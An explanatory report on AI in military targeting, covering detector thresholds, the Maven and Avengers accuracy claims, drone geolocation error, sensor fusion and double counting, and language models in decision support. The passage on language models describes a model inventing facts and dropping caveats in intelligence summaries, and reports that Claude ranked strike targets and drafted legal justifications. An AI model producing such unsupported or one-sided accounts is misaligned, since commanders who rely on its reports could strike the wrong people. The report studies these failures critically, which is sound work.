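The right threshold depends on what the alerts are for and who can check them. A unit hunting for a missile launcher that could hit a city may accept 68 hours of checking to find 15 more vehicles. A small staff with one analyst on duty can't, and at the low threshold most of its alerts will wait unread or get only a glance. The right threshold also depends on the class of object. A system that uses the same threshold for alerts that may lead to target nominations and for warnings that people are near a target will do one of these jobs badly. A high threshold is cautious for the first but reckless for the second, because the crew won't know about anyone who scores just below it.

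Officials and journalists most often cite "accuracy", which can hide all of this. In the example, the detector is right about 9,772 of the 10,000 tiles, an accuracy of 97.7 per cent, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent.

### What Maven achieved

The first public figures for Project Maven came from its leaders. *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Government Executive, December 2017) reported on a trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, in which Maven's software processed video from a ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. The team updated the model six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to around 80 per cent.

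Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the updates mattered because the team had trained the model on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, and the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the footage. This is distribution shift, and retraining on the spot was a sensible response. But the 80 per cent came from the same place the team had just retrained the model for. Shanahan said that the first five days of any real deployment were important for such refinement, which implies that a unit in a new area should expect a result closer to the first figure than to 80 per cent.

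Kraus reports much worse results from Somalia in the same period, where more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, a precision of less than 50 per cent. Somalia is not in the Middle East, so the two accounts may concern different units. Shanahan's figures also include building types, and buildings don't move or hide. The special operators in Somalia also judged the software by whether it helped them, which is a harder test than a trial by its developers.

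In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, although many potential users in the military remained reluctant. Manson told Bateman that in Afghanistan the software began to pick out people whom human screeners had missed. Neither account includes a detection rate. Software can find a person everyone else missed and still be wrong more often than right, so the successes users remember are a poor guide to its precision.

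Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 produced another distribution shift. In Manson's account, the Americans' models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, so staff asked Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for better ones. The companies retrained the models overnight on images of the long column of vehicles heading for Kyiv. Those images would help a model detect tanks on open roads in winter, but would do less to prepare it for the same tanks under trees in summer.

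The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from the Pentagon, and Bloomberg published them in 2024. Other outlets have reported them differently. Nordot reported that soldiers using various kinds of imagery could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. In March 2026 Military Times applied the same 84 and 60 per cent to "objects" in general, and reported that Maven fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. That wording would suggest that Maven also fails in fog, although Nordot mentioned only snow.

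On these figures, people clearly did better than the software, provided they looked at every picture. Armies bought the software because analysts don't look at them all. If analysts have time for a tenth of the footage and identify 84 per cent of the tanks in it, they find about eight tanks in every hundred. Software that processes all the footage and identifies 60 per cent finds 60. It also produces false alarms for analysts, but neither outlet gives the rate.

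The figures are also at least two years old. CSIS says that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer detection rate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven in telling an object from a non-object, which is easier than telling a tank from a truck. Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for the slow adoption. She bases her case on its ability to notice change across wide areas and follow known objects over time. A model can do both usefully even if it often gets the exact type of a vehicle wrong, so her view is compatible with the 60 per cent figure.

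### What Avengers achieved

At the London Defence Conference in 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said the Avengers software can identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds (*Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*). The ministry did not give the vehicle types, weather or altitude behind these figures, or a false-alarm rate.

As worded, the 70 per cent is a recall figure. Measuring recall requires knowing how many vehicles the video contains, and the ministry did not explain how it determined that number. The usual method is to count the vehicles that human analysts found in the same video, which can overstate recall. Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 vehicles, and analysts find 80 of them. If the software finds 56 of those 80, its measured recall is 70 per cent. But the 20 vehicles that the analysts missed are probably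 the hardest to see. If the software finds only four of them, it has found 60 of the 100 vehicles, and its true recall is 60 per cent.

The 2.2-second figure is also hard to interpret without knowing when timing began. It could have been when the vehicle first appeared in the picture or when the server received the frame. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says "in as little as 2.2 seconds", so the figure is the best case. Officials may quote speed because it is easier to measure than correctness. A speaker quoted by The Cipher Brief called the speed of an American computer-vision programme's models the best measure of how good a year the programme had had, and reported an 80 per cent improvement in delay.

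The ministry made a broader claim on 10 August 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs* reports that AI in DELTA now analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of "all enemy targets" in real time, by day and by night. Its labelled training frames cover infantry and aircraft as well as tanks, artillery and air defences. People on foot are much harder to detect than tanks, so if the ministry took a new measurement that included them, the system has improved a good deal since 2025. The ministry may equally have repeated the old percentage with looser wording.

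Digital State says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but this claim doesn't include a detection rate. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged, but that it works well in large offensives, where they are not. His experience is with semi-autonomous attack drones, which carry smaller computers than a command post and have to lock on to a target as well as detect it. His figure is an estimate, and he did not say how many targets it covers.

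His estimate and the ministry's figure can both be right. Suppose the software finds 95 of 100 vehicles in the open and 45 of 100 under nets. Overall it finds 140 of 200, or 70 per cent. A commander whose sector contains only hidden vehicles should plan on 45 per cent, but can't work that out from the overall average alone.

Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, relaying the New York Times, quotes the head of a company that trained a combat model on Ukrainian data as saying that its rate of false signals was below 5 per cent during training. In the example of 10,000 tiles, a rate of 5 per cent would mean 495 false alarms if it is a share of empty tiles, but only about four if it is a share of alerts. A buyer would need to ask which he meant, and how the model performed on footage from outside its training.

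### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Date | System | Published figure | Objects counted | Stated conditions | Likely measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Maven | 60%, then 80% (Government Executive) | People, cars, building types | One area in the Middle East, after retraining there | Unclear |
| From late 2017 | Maven | Over half of detections wrong (Kraus) | People and vehicles | Operations in Somalia | Precision |
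| 2024 | Maven | 60%; soldiers 84% (Nordot) | Tanks | Various imagery; 30% in snow | Recall or naming |
| 2025 | Avengers | 70% (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence) | Vehicles and equipment | None | Recall |
| March 2026 | Aero Center's drones | Under half (Military Times) | Camouflaged targets | Ukrainian front | Recall, including lock-on |
| August 2026 | AI in DELTA | 70% (Interfax-Ukraine) | "All enemy targets" | Day and night | Recall |

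Maven's 60 per cent and Avengers' 70 per cent measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that the Ukrainian system is better. The Maven figure is for naming a tank correctly, while the 2025 Avengers figure is for vehicles and equipment of unspecified kinds. If a detector marks 80 of 100 tanks as vehicles of some sort and labels 60 of them "tank", its developer can truthfully publish either 80 or 60 per cent, depending on how specific the classes are. The Maven figure may also come partly from satellite pictures, whereas the Avengers figure comes from video, which gives the software many chances to detect the same vehicle.

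Conditions can matter more than the choice of system. Maven's rate halved in snow, a far bigger difference than the ten points between Maven and Avengers. A system that scored 70 per cent over summer fields might do worse in winter than one that scored 60 per cent across several seasons.

Recall measures the share of real objects that the software finds, while precision measures the share of its detections that are correct. If the software finds 70 per cent of vehicles, a commander knows roughly how many it misses but not how many alerts are false. The operators in Somalia knew that most alerts were wrong but could not tell how many fighters the software had missed. A review of Manson's book reports a third kind of measure for Maven in Ukraine, ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 50 square kilometres would produce 500 false detections. Whether that is tolerable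 depends on how many real vehicles are detected alongside them and how many people are free to check.

A fair comparison of two detectors would use the same recordings, class list and rules for counting a detection as correct, and would report recall and false alarms together at several thresholds. None of the figures in the table comes from such a test.

### A detected vehicle or person is not yet an enemy

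Even a person detector that made no mistakes would leave open the most important question, which is who is a fighter and who is a civilian. Suppose a drone films a village with 190 civilians and ten fighters, and the software draws a box around each of them labelled only "person". Its recall and precision are both 100 per cent, but its output doesn't show which ten people are fighters.

Class names can imply more than the image shows. Labelling someone "infantry", one of the categories in Ukraine's training data, instead of "person" adds a judgement about who they are, based on the same few pixels. The model may respond to a helmet, a rifle or the way people are spaced along a path. A medic, a hunter or a soldier trying to surrender can match that pattern. The label "enemy vehicle" has the same problem. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so correctly identifying the type does not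 show whose tank it is. Painted markings might, if the camera can resolve them and nobody has copied them.

Finer labels help with some decisions. Pierson writes that for analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, because the difference can have operational, legal and escalation consequences. Finer labels also require better training data, which are harder to obtain and keep current. But even the finest label only describes equipment. It doesn't show whether a truck is carrying ammunition or vegetables, and someone may have to watch a man in a field for an hour to tell whether he is a lookout or a shepherd.

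Sometimes users decide in advance what a detected object will count as. Manson told Bateman that American planners are considering what they would accept in a war at sea in the Pacific. If they had declared a section of ocean a combat zone and given civilian ships time to leave, they might use software that could detect that something was there but not identify which ship it was. They would then label whatever it detected "enemy" because they believed everyone else had left. The software cannot test that belief, and it would mark a fishing boat with a broken engine, or an American vessel, the same way.

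## Placing detections on a map and merging them with other reports

A detector gives a truck's position in a picture, for example 1,210 pixels from the left edge and 640 from the top. Geolocation turns this into a position on the ground, and data fusion then merges it with other reports. An error in either step can make the map show a correctly labelled truck in the wrong field, or show one truck as two.

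### From a pixel to a point on the ground

*Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), which describes field tests with small drones that look for people, explains how the software calculates a detected object's coordinates. The software takes the pixel at the centre of the detection box. It works out the camera's position and direction from the drone's position and tilt when the camera took the frame, and from the angle of the gimbal, the motorised mount that turns the camera. It then projects a straight line from the camera through the pixel and takes the point where the line meets a stored model of the terrain as the object's location.

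The position error caused by a small error in the camera's angle grows quickly as the view becomes shallower. If a drone is at height h above level ground and the camera points at an angle θ below the horizontal, the camera's line of sight meets the ground at a horizontal distance of h / tan θ. At a height of 1,000 metres and an angle of 45 degrees, that distance is 1,000 metres, and a one-degree error in the recorded angle moves the calculated point by about 35 metres. At the same height and an angle of 20 degrees, the distance is about 2,750 metres, and a one-degree error moves the point by about 150 metres.

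| Camera angle below horizontal | Distance along the ground | Error from 1° up or down | Error from 1° left or right | Error from 10 m of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (straight down) | 0 m | 17 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 45° | 1,000 m | 35 m | 17 m | 10 m |
| 20° | 2,750 m | 150 m | 48 m | 27 m |
| 10° | 5,670 m | 580 m | 99 m | 57 m |

Small drones often measure their heading badly, so errors to the left or right can matter more than the table suggests. *Representing Substantial Heading Uncertainty for Accurate Geolocation by Small UAVs*, from Carnegie Mellon University, identifies heading as often the main cause of wrong coordinates. If the heading is off by five degrees, the point in the 20-degree row moves 240 metres sideways.

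A drone's stated position accuracy is a poor guide to how accurately it can locate a target. *Distant Object Localisation from Noisy Image Segmentation Sequences* (2025) describes a drone that filmed a target about 1,770 metres away. The manufacturer gave a horizontal hovering accuracy of 1.5 metres but no accuracy figure for the camera's angle. At that distance, a one-degree error in the angle amounts to 31 metres, twenty times the published figure. The paper also used a better-instrumented camera with a stated heading error of 0.08 degrees, or about one metre at a distance of 700 metres.

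Terrain height matters too. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL demonstrates unmanned air vehicle target localization capability* describes a target-location program that uses the height of the ground directly below the aircraft, which works on flat land. If the truck stands on a rise 30 metres higher than the ground under the drone, and the camera looks down at 20 degrees, the program will place the truck 82 metres too far away. Confusing two ways of measuring height can cause an error of the same size. Satellite receivers measure height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while many maps use height above sea level, and in some regions the two differ by tens of metres.

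The drone must also match each frame to the moment it was captured. If the drone is turning at ten degrees a second, a timing error of only a tenth of a second produces the one-degree error in the table.

Published field tests report small errors, but mostly at short range. *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (2024) measured average errors of 1.3, 2.5 and 2.9 metres from heights of 10, 20 and 30 metres, and found that accuracy fell as the camera turned away from straight down. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, the average error was about 1.5 metres when the drone pointed its camera at known coordinates. When the software had to locate a detected person, the task that matters for military use, some errors exceeded ten metres. The causes included altitude readings that differed from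 the terrain model by several metres and, at one site, poor satellite positioning. NIFC's *Data Accuracy*, a set of training slides on drone data for American firefighters, advises crews to be cautious about target coordinates taken from video and to keep the gimbal angle small.

### One truck, two symbols

Suppose the drone in the truck case films the farm from the south at 06:40 and from the north at 08:25, both times from 1,000 metres up with its camera pointing 20 degrees below horizontal. Its gimbal reads one degree too steep, which shifts the calculated position towards the drone. The first pass therefore puts the truck 150 metres south of its real position, and the second puts it 150 metres north. The map now shows two trucks 300 metres apart, and an intelligence officer looking for a supply unit may take them for part of a convoy.

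Developers can set the software to merge detections that are close together. But if it merges everything within 300 metres, it will also merge the truck with a tractor in the next yard. The merged symbol may then combine the label from one vehicle with the position of the other.

Averaging over more video does not necessarily reduce the error. On a straight pass, a gimbal that reads one degree too steep shifts the point in every frame in much the same direction, so the average of a thousand frames is still wrong. If the drone flies a full circle around the truck, the calculated points form a ring centred close to the truck. An analyst who sees such a ring, or pairs of symbols lined up with the drone's route, has good reason to suspect the camera angle. A constant error in the drone's satellite position is harder to notice, because it moves every point the same way whichever way the drone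 flies.

### How software merges reports

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, describes how robots merge reports. The same procedure works for sensors on one vehicle and for several drones watching the same target.

The software first converts all the reports to the same coordinates and orders them by time of measurement. Gammelli and colleagues stress the difference between this and the time of arrival. In their example, a radar measurement made at 1.000 seconds reaches the computer at 1.030 seconds, and an estimate that uses the arrival time will be wrong. Delays at a command post can be much longer. In the five minutes it may take someone to type a message, a truck travelling at 40 km/h covers over three kilometres. To use a late report properly, the software has to go back to the time of measurement, insert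 the report there and recalculate everything since.

Messages can also get lost. In the 2025 field tests, one drone sent a person's coordinates to a second drone, which then had to turn and look. This worked repeatedly with simulated drones and real computers, but on a real farm, longer delays caused some messages to be lost, and the developers had to change the receiving software.

Next, the software decides which reports concern the same object. It compares the distance between two reports with the distance that their errors could explain. Suppose two reports place a truck 120 metres apart, and each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 metres. Two such reports on one truck would typically differ by about 28 metres, so the gap is more than four times the typical difference. A common rule accepts matches up to about three times the typical difference, which keeps 99 per cent of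 true matches if the stated errors are right. The software therefore records two trucks. If each report had a typical error of 60 metres, it would accept the same gap as a match.

As a result, a vague report can match many detections. The radio intercept that puts a supply unit within a kilometre of the farm fits every truck in that area. It makes all of them somewhat more likely to be military, but it cannot show which one belongs to the unit. When several matches are plausible, simple software picks the nearest. More careful methods keep several matches open until later reports favour one, which takes more computing.

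The software then combines the matched reports. For positions, many systems use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter predicts where the object should be by now and widens the uncertainty to allow for the time that has passed. When a new report arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position. The more precise the report is compared with the prediction, the further the estimate moves. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 50 metres, the new report has one of 10 metres, and they lie 52 metres apart. The filter weights each by the inverse square of its error, so the report counts 25 times as much as the prediction, and the new estimate puts the truck 2 metres from the reported position.

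These weights depend on the stated error of each source. A drone with a stated error of 10 metres but a faulty gimbal will pull the estimate to the wrong place, and the map will show the result as precise.

Finally, the software updates, keeps or deletes the track. Gammelli and colleagues describe systems that increase a track's uncertainty while the object goes undetected, and delete the track after a set time. A self-driving car's sensors observe the road continuously, so a missing detection is evidence that the object has gone, but on a military map it is evidence only if a drone has observed the place again.

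### When the second report repeats the first

To combine evidence about what an object is, software can use Bayes' rule. In its odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If a detector labels 72 per cent of military trucks and 12 per cent of civilian trucks "military truck", that label has a likelihood ratio of 6.

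Suppose one in ten trucks at farms like this one is military, so the odds before any report are 1 to 9. A first report with a likelihood ratio of 6 changes the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. A second, independent report with the same ratio changes them to 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. But if the second report only repeats the first, the probability is still 40 per cent, and staff who treat the two as independent will be twice as confident as the evidence supports.

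This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. An analyst adds the truck to the map. A brigade officer sees the entry and warns a nearby platoon. The platoon mentions "an enemy truck at the farm" in its evening message, and a program that reads messages turns this into a new entry. The map now has a drone detection, a brigade warning and a platoon report. They come from different units, at different times and in different words, but all three originate from one drone pass at 06:40. If the software treats them as independent, it calculates odds of 216 to 9, or a probability of 96 per cent.

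Copies of a report look like corroboration because they agree. Two separate measurements of a truck will normally differ by some tens of metres, so two reports with coordinates identical to the metre probably have the same origin. Rounding or retyping the coordinates can hide this clue. Jonathan Atwood, a former US Army platoon leader who now runs a technology company, told Shephard Media in *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data* that hearing several people report by radio quickly became confusing, and that today's data systems have made the confusion worse. He has a product to promote, but an officer in that position is unlikely to trace each report to its origin.

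Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Two analysts watching the same video see the same blurred pixels, but one may notice something the other missed. If the second analyst's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2 given the first's, it raises the probability from 40 to 57 per cent.

The same mistake affects positions. *State Estimation* (2026) describes circular reasoning between two computers that take turns sending each other their estimates and treat each estimate they receive as new evidence. Suppose two command posts each measure a truck's position once, with a typical error of 100 metres. Combining the two measurements properly reduces this to about 71 metres. After six messages back and forth, the software at one post will report an error of about 22 metres, although nobody has measured the truck's position again.

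### Provenance and cautious fusion

The most direct protection against double counting is to record provenance by giving every entry an identifier for the original observation. The software can then count that observation once, however many people repeat it. Gammelli and colleagues describe two drones tracking the same target. Each sends the ground station only the information its new measurements add, and the station adds these contributions to a shared starting estimate. The result is as good as if the station had received all the raw measurements. They also advise including the uncertainty and the time of measurement in messages.

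But keeping provenance complete is difficult. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that in a large network it quickly becomes impossible to know which sensor supplied which information. Intelligence agencies also have a reason to leave provenance out, because naming a source may expose it. A brigade that receives an anonymous report of a truck-sized shape beside the barn cannot tell whether the report is based on the satellite picture already on the map.

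Social media posts are especially prone to copying, and a hundred posts about a convoy may all repeat one photograph. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data and can also take in social media posts. Wood and colleagues draw their account largely from Palantir's own claims and warn that journalists often echo the company's marketing. A buyer would need to ask how the product recognises repeated posts.

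When the software cannot tell how far two estimates depend on each other, it can use covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. Ordinary fusion adds the full weight of both estimates. Covariance intersection gives them shares that add up to one, for example half and half:

1 / new variance = ω / first variance + (1 − ω) / second variance

Variance is the square of the typical error, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the software sets to minimize the new variance. For positions on a map, the same formula uses matrices, which describe errors in every direction. Forsling and colleagues explain that the resulting uncertainty is never too small, even if the estimates are connected in unknown ways, as long as each estimate does not understate its own error. The method therefore guards against copied reports but not against an unnoticed gimbal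 fault.

Covariance intersection may gain nothing from a second report, even when that report is real corroboration. If two estimates each have a typical error of 20 metres, ordinary fusion gives 14 metres and covariance intersection gives 20. When one estimate is better than the other in every direction, the method may keep it and ignore the other. It helps most when the estimates have their largest errors in different directions. Suppose one drone looks from the south and another from the east, and each has a typical error of 150 metres along its line of sight and 50 metres across it. Covariance intersection gives an error of 67 metres in both directions, compared with 47 metres if the estimates were known to be independent.

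*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this difference to not knowing how the estimates are related, and argues that measuring the relation therefore has value. In one example from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), the method's stated uncertainty is far wider than necessary. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates whose relation is completely unknown, but this is not necessarily true for three or more.

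Staff can apply the same caution to labels by counting only the strongest of several reports that may have a common origin. In the truck example, they would keep the estimate at 40 per cent. If the second report was in fact independent, that estimate would be too low, because the correct figure would be 80 per cent. If the target were a missile launcher instead of a truck, it might escape as a result. When staff are considering an attack, it is usually safer to find out where the second report came from or to send a drone for another look.

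### Other ways a map misleads

**Old entries** accumulate if nobody removes them. If units add 30 vehicles a day to a map and the average vehicle stays in place for one day, the map will show 900 vehicles after a month without deletions. Only about 30 of them will still be there. Wrong entries accumulated in this way for DELTA's early users. Records of buildings can also become outdated, and one such record led to the strike on Minab in Iran. Signs of the problem include entries much older than the time such objects usually stay in place, and more enemy vehicles on the map than the enemy is thought to have.

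Automatic deletion can remove objects that are still there. Deleting everything after two hours would clear away trucks that have moved, but also a gun that has stayed under camouflage netting all week. A better design gives each class of object its own lifetime and fades the symbol as the sighting ages. The date of the last observation should remain visible, because correcting a spelling mistake may otherwise make a month-old entry look new.

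**Conflicting labels** are useful information, which software can lose by keeping only one of them. Suppose a drone's detector labels the truck "military", with a likelihood ratio of 6, and an observer on the ground calls it a farm vehicle, with equally strong evidence the other way. The two reports cancel out, and the probability returns to 10 per cent. Software that keeps only the newest report, or the one with the highest score, might show "military truck" with no sign of the disagreement. Scores from two different detectors may also not be comparable. If a map has thousands of entries and none is marked "disputed", a person or the software is probably resolving disagreements without showing them.

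A neat map symbol can look far more certain than the data behind it. The truck appears as a small diamond beside the barn, and its coordinates may have enough digits to specify a square metre. Zooming in makes the position look more exact, but it is no more accurate. If the typical error is 150 metres in one direction and 48 metres in the other, an ellipse drawn to that size covers more than two hectares, enough for the barn, the farmhouse and part of the road. The developers who used their own system in the 2025 field tests wrote that they were sometimes unaware of how uncertain it was at that moment. Software can draw the ellipse on the map, and a user who never sees one has reason to ask whether the software has the error figures.

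**Missing layers** can be more dangerous than wrong enemy symbols. A map that shows enemy vehicles accurately may omit a friendly patrol whose radio has failed, or a school that has become a shelter. Partners may also hold this information on separate systems, or a user may have switched off a layer to reduce clutter. If the map shows 40 enemy symbols in a town but no clinic, school or shelter, data is almost certainly missing. Another sign of missing data is a friendly unit that reports by radio but does not appear on the screen.

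**Jamming and false signals** affect the estimate of the drone's position. Jamming blocks satellite navigation, while spoofing supplies a false position. If a false signal places the drone 500 metres east of its true position, every detection also shifts 500 metres east, while the software may still report an error of a few metres. Analysts can check for this by comparing landmarks in the video, such as a crossroads or bridge, with the map. If all the landmarks are off by the same amount, the drone's position is probably wrong.

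Software can make a similar comparison. *ScalLoc* (2026) matches a drone's thermal images with a satellite map, and in tests it met its position threshold about 69 per cent of the time. Adding errors of up to 10 degrees to the camera's recorded up-or-down angle reduced this to 63 per cent. A position from such a system may be better than none, but an army using it should widen the margin of error for every detection that depends on it.

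Fusion software can also detect when one sensor's measurements repeatedly conflict with those of the others. Gammelli and colleagues describe a camera in heavy rain whose measurements repeatedly fail a consistency test, so the software gives it less weight until the rain stops. This requires another sensor that still works. If every drone in the area relies on the same false satellite signal, their measurements will match, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

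**An empty area** on the map may mean that the enemy is absent, or that nobody has looked. Suppose staff think there is a 50 per cent chance of a vehicle in a wood. If a drone searches the wood with a detector that finds 70 per cent of vehicles and gets no alert, the probability falls to about 23 per cent. If nets reduce the detection rate to 45 per cent, it falls only to about 35 per cent. If no drone has flown there, it stays at 50 per cent. All three cases look the same on an ordinary map. To tell them apart, users need another layer that shows which ground the drones have filmed, when, and whether in enough detail for the detector to work.

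### What the 2026 exercises demonstrated

The US Army tried sensor fusion in Operation Condor, part of the Combined Resolve 26-07 exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. *Multi-Domain Sensor Fusion* (Vandergriff, 2026), the Army's own account, reports that a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division used more than 400 drones across six commands and combined data from acoustic, radio, radar and infrared sensors close to where the sensors collected it.

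In training, soldiers with electronic-warfare equipment located the ground stations from which other soldiers controlled drones. They passed on the location, and someone else flew a drone there to check visually before the unit called for an attack. In another scenario, an acoustic sensor detected a formation and a drone confirmed it. A microphone and a camera go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two programs that process the same video. The drone's confirmation is not completely independent, though, because its crew already expects to find an enemy there.

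Vandergriff says that combining data near the sensors reduces the load on the network and on intelligence soldiers. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a system that sends only finished detections uses the least bandwidth but leaves the receiver least able to correct an earlier mistake, a drawback the release does not discuss. The brigade's data also went to a corps headquarters, where staff used it to make predictive heat maps of enemy movements. A duplicate created at the brigade could have appeared on those maps as heavier enemy activity.

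The Army planned to assess how quickly information led to decisions, how much earlier units received warnings, how well they avoided emitting signals, whether the network kept working despite interference and whether AI reduced analysts' work. The account gives no results. Even good results would not have shown whether the merged picture was correct. Exercise organisers can find out where the opposing force's vehicles are, so they could measure how far each symbol is from its vehicle, how many vehicles appear twice, how many symbols match nothing and how long outdated entries stay on the map.

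An earlier exercise, Condor Rebirth, took place at Fort Hood in Texas in March 2026. Colonel James Leidenberg, the intelligence officer of III Armored Corps, told the U.S. Department of War that the aim was to give soldiers and commanders a "clear, complete picture". Fusion can make a picture clearer, but the picture will still lack anything that no sensor has observed.

The Army held another exercise, Arcane Thunder 26, in the United States and Europe in April, combining cyber, space, electronic-warfare and conventional forces. Despite the word "validate" in its headline, U.S. Army's *Army, allies validate multi-domain ops at Arcane Thunder 26* (2026), dated 7 April, announces an exercise in which the Army and its allies "will participate". U.S. Army's *Army pushes the boundaries of next-gen warfare* shows the exercise under way on 18 April, with a technician displaying a 3D-printed drone.

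## Turning the merged picture into recommendations

Once the truck is on the map, software can alert an analyst to it, mention it in a summary, rank it against other targets, use it to forecast what the enemy will do, or build a plan around it. The table orders these outputs by how much human judgement they replace.

| Output | Example from the farm | What a person no longer decides | Data it needs | What would show it wrong |
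|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | "Possible military truck beside barn" | What deserves a look | A recent observation and a threshold | A second look at the same place |
| Summary | A paragraph on the night's activity | What the reader needs to know | Full reports, with sources and times | A sentence that no report supports, or an important report left out |
| Ranking of targets | The truck is fourth of 140 | What matters most | The whole list, and a value for each kind of object | Worthless items at the top, or valuable ones at the bottom |
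| Forecast | "Supply convoy likely tomorrow night" | What the enemy will probably do | Past enemy activity, and a record of where sensors looked | Events that differ from forecasts written down beforehand |
| Course of action | "Send a second drone and hold a battery ready" | What friendly forces should do | All of the above, plus friendly forces, fuel, weapons, weather, legal limits and the commander's aim | A limit that the plan breaks, or a better plan from the same facts |

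A course of action is much harder to check than an alert. Anyone can check an alert by looking again, but a commander carries out only one plan and never sees what the others would have achieved.

A ranking depends on values that somebody chose. Suppose the software multiplies an object's value by the probability that its label is right, and staff have set a supply truck's value at 5 and a missile launcher's at 50. An object with a 40 per cent chance of being a truck scores 2, and one with a 10 per cent chance of being a launcher scores 5, so the possible launcher ranks higher. That ranking is sensible for sending drones to look but dangerous for choosing what to attack, because the possible launcher is probably something else. If staff cut the launcher's value to 15, its score falls to 1.5 and the truck moves ahead, with no new information about the enemy. A commander who sees only the ranking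 can't tell whether an item is near the top because the evidence is strong or because the value is high.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs US Air Force experiments with such software, distinguishes two roles in this shift. A human in the loop helps to create the decision, while a human on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted, prioritised and sequenced, and makes only some final decisions. An army can therefore truthfully say that a person always decides, even though the software does most of the work behind the decision.

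### What language models add

A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. In decision support, it can process text such as patrol reports, chat messages and transcripts of intercepted calls. An officer can ask what happened near a particular farm this week and get a one-paragraph summary instead of having to read 300 reports. The model can also translate, turn a typed report into a map entry, and draft orders.

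Its main weakness is that likely words may not be true. Suppose the model receives the three reports on the farm and writes: "An enemy supply truck arrived at the farm this morning. Satellite imagery confirms its location." No report mentioned an arrival, so the model invented it. It also left out the detector's "possible" and the 0.81. The satellite picture is two days old, so it can't confirm where a truck was this morning. Yet the text reads as smoothly as if ten independent observers had seen the truck.

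Caveats are especially easy to lose when one summary feeds another. If a battalion, a brigade and a division each summarise the report from below and leave out a third of its caveats, only about 30 per cent of the original caveats reach the top.

Developers can reduce fabricated claims by making the model answer only from documents that people have checked, and by linking every sentence to its source so that a reviewer can compare the two. This comparison does little to catch omissions, because a missing sentence has no link, and it doesn't catch errors in the source itself. Testers can plant known facts and caveats in reports, give them to the model, then count the unsupported sentences, lost caveats and omitted reports in its summary. They should include a night when no drone flew, and fail the model if it writes "no enemy activity" instead of saying that nobody looked.

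In October 2025, leaders in the US Army's artillery community hoped that AI would one day scan the battlefield and tell soldiers where to aim, but they thought the technology was nowhere near what they needed, according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025). Five months later, journalists were reporting that a language model had helped choose targets in a war.

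### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. In March 2026 Military Times reported that Claude was embedded in the Maven Smart System, where it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The article gives no source for either claim. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* says Claude allowed the United States to strike over 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours.

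Other accounts describe a more limited role for Claude. El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude*, relaying the BBC, says Maven used Claude to organise and process intelligence, and that military staff also used it in operations against Iran. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations as its reported uses across the department and national security agencies. Claude's presence in Maven is well supported, but its role in ranking targets and drafting legal justifications remains unconfirmed. A model that ranks targets takes over part of the decision about which targets matter, which staff would still make themselves if it only sorted reports. Drafting a justification is riskier still if the model is asked only for reasons to strike, because it will probably leave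 out reasons not to.

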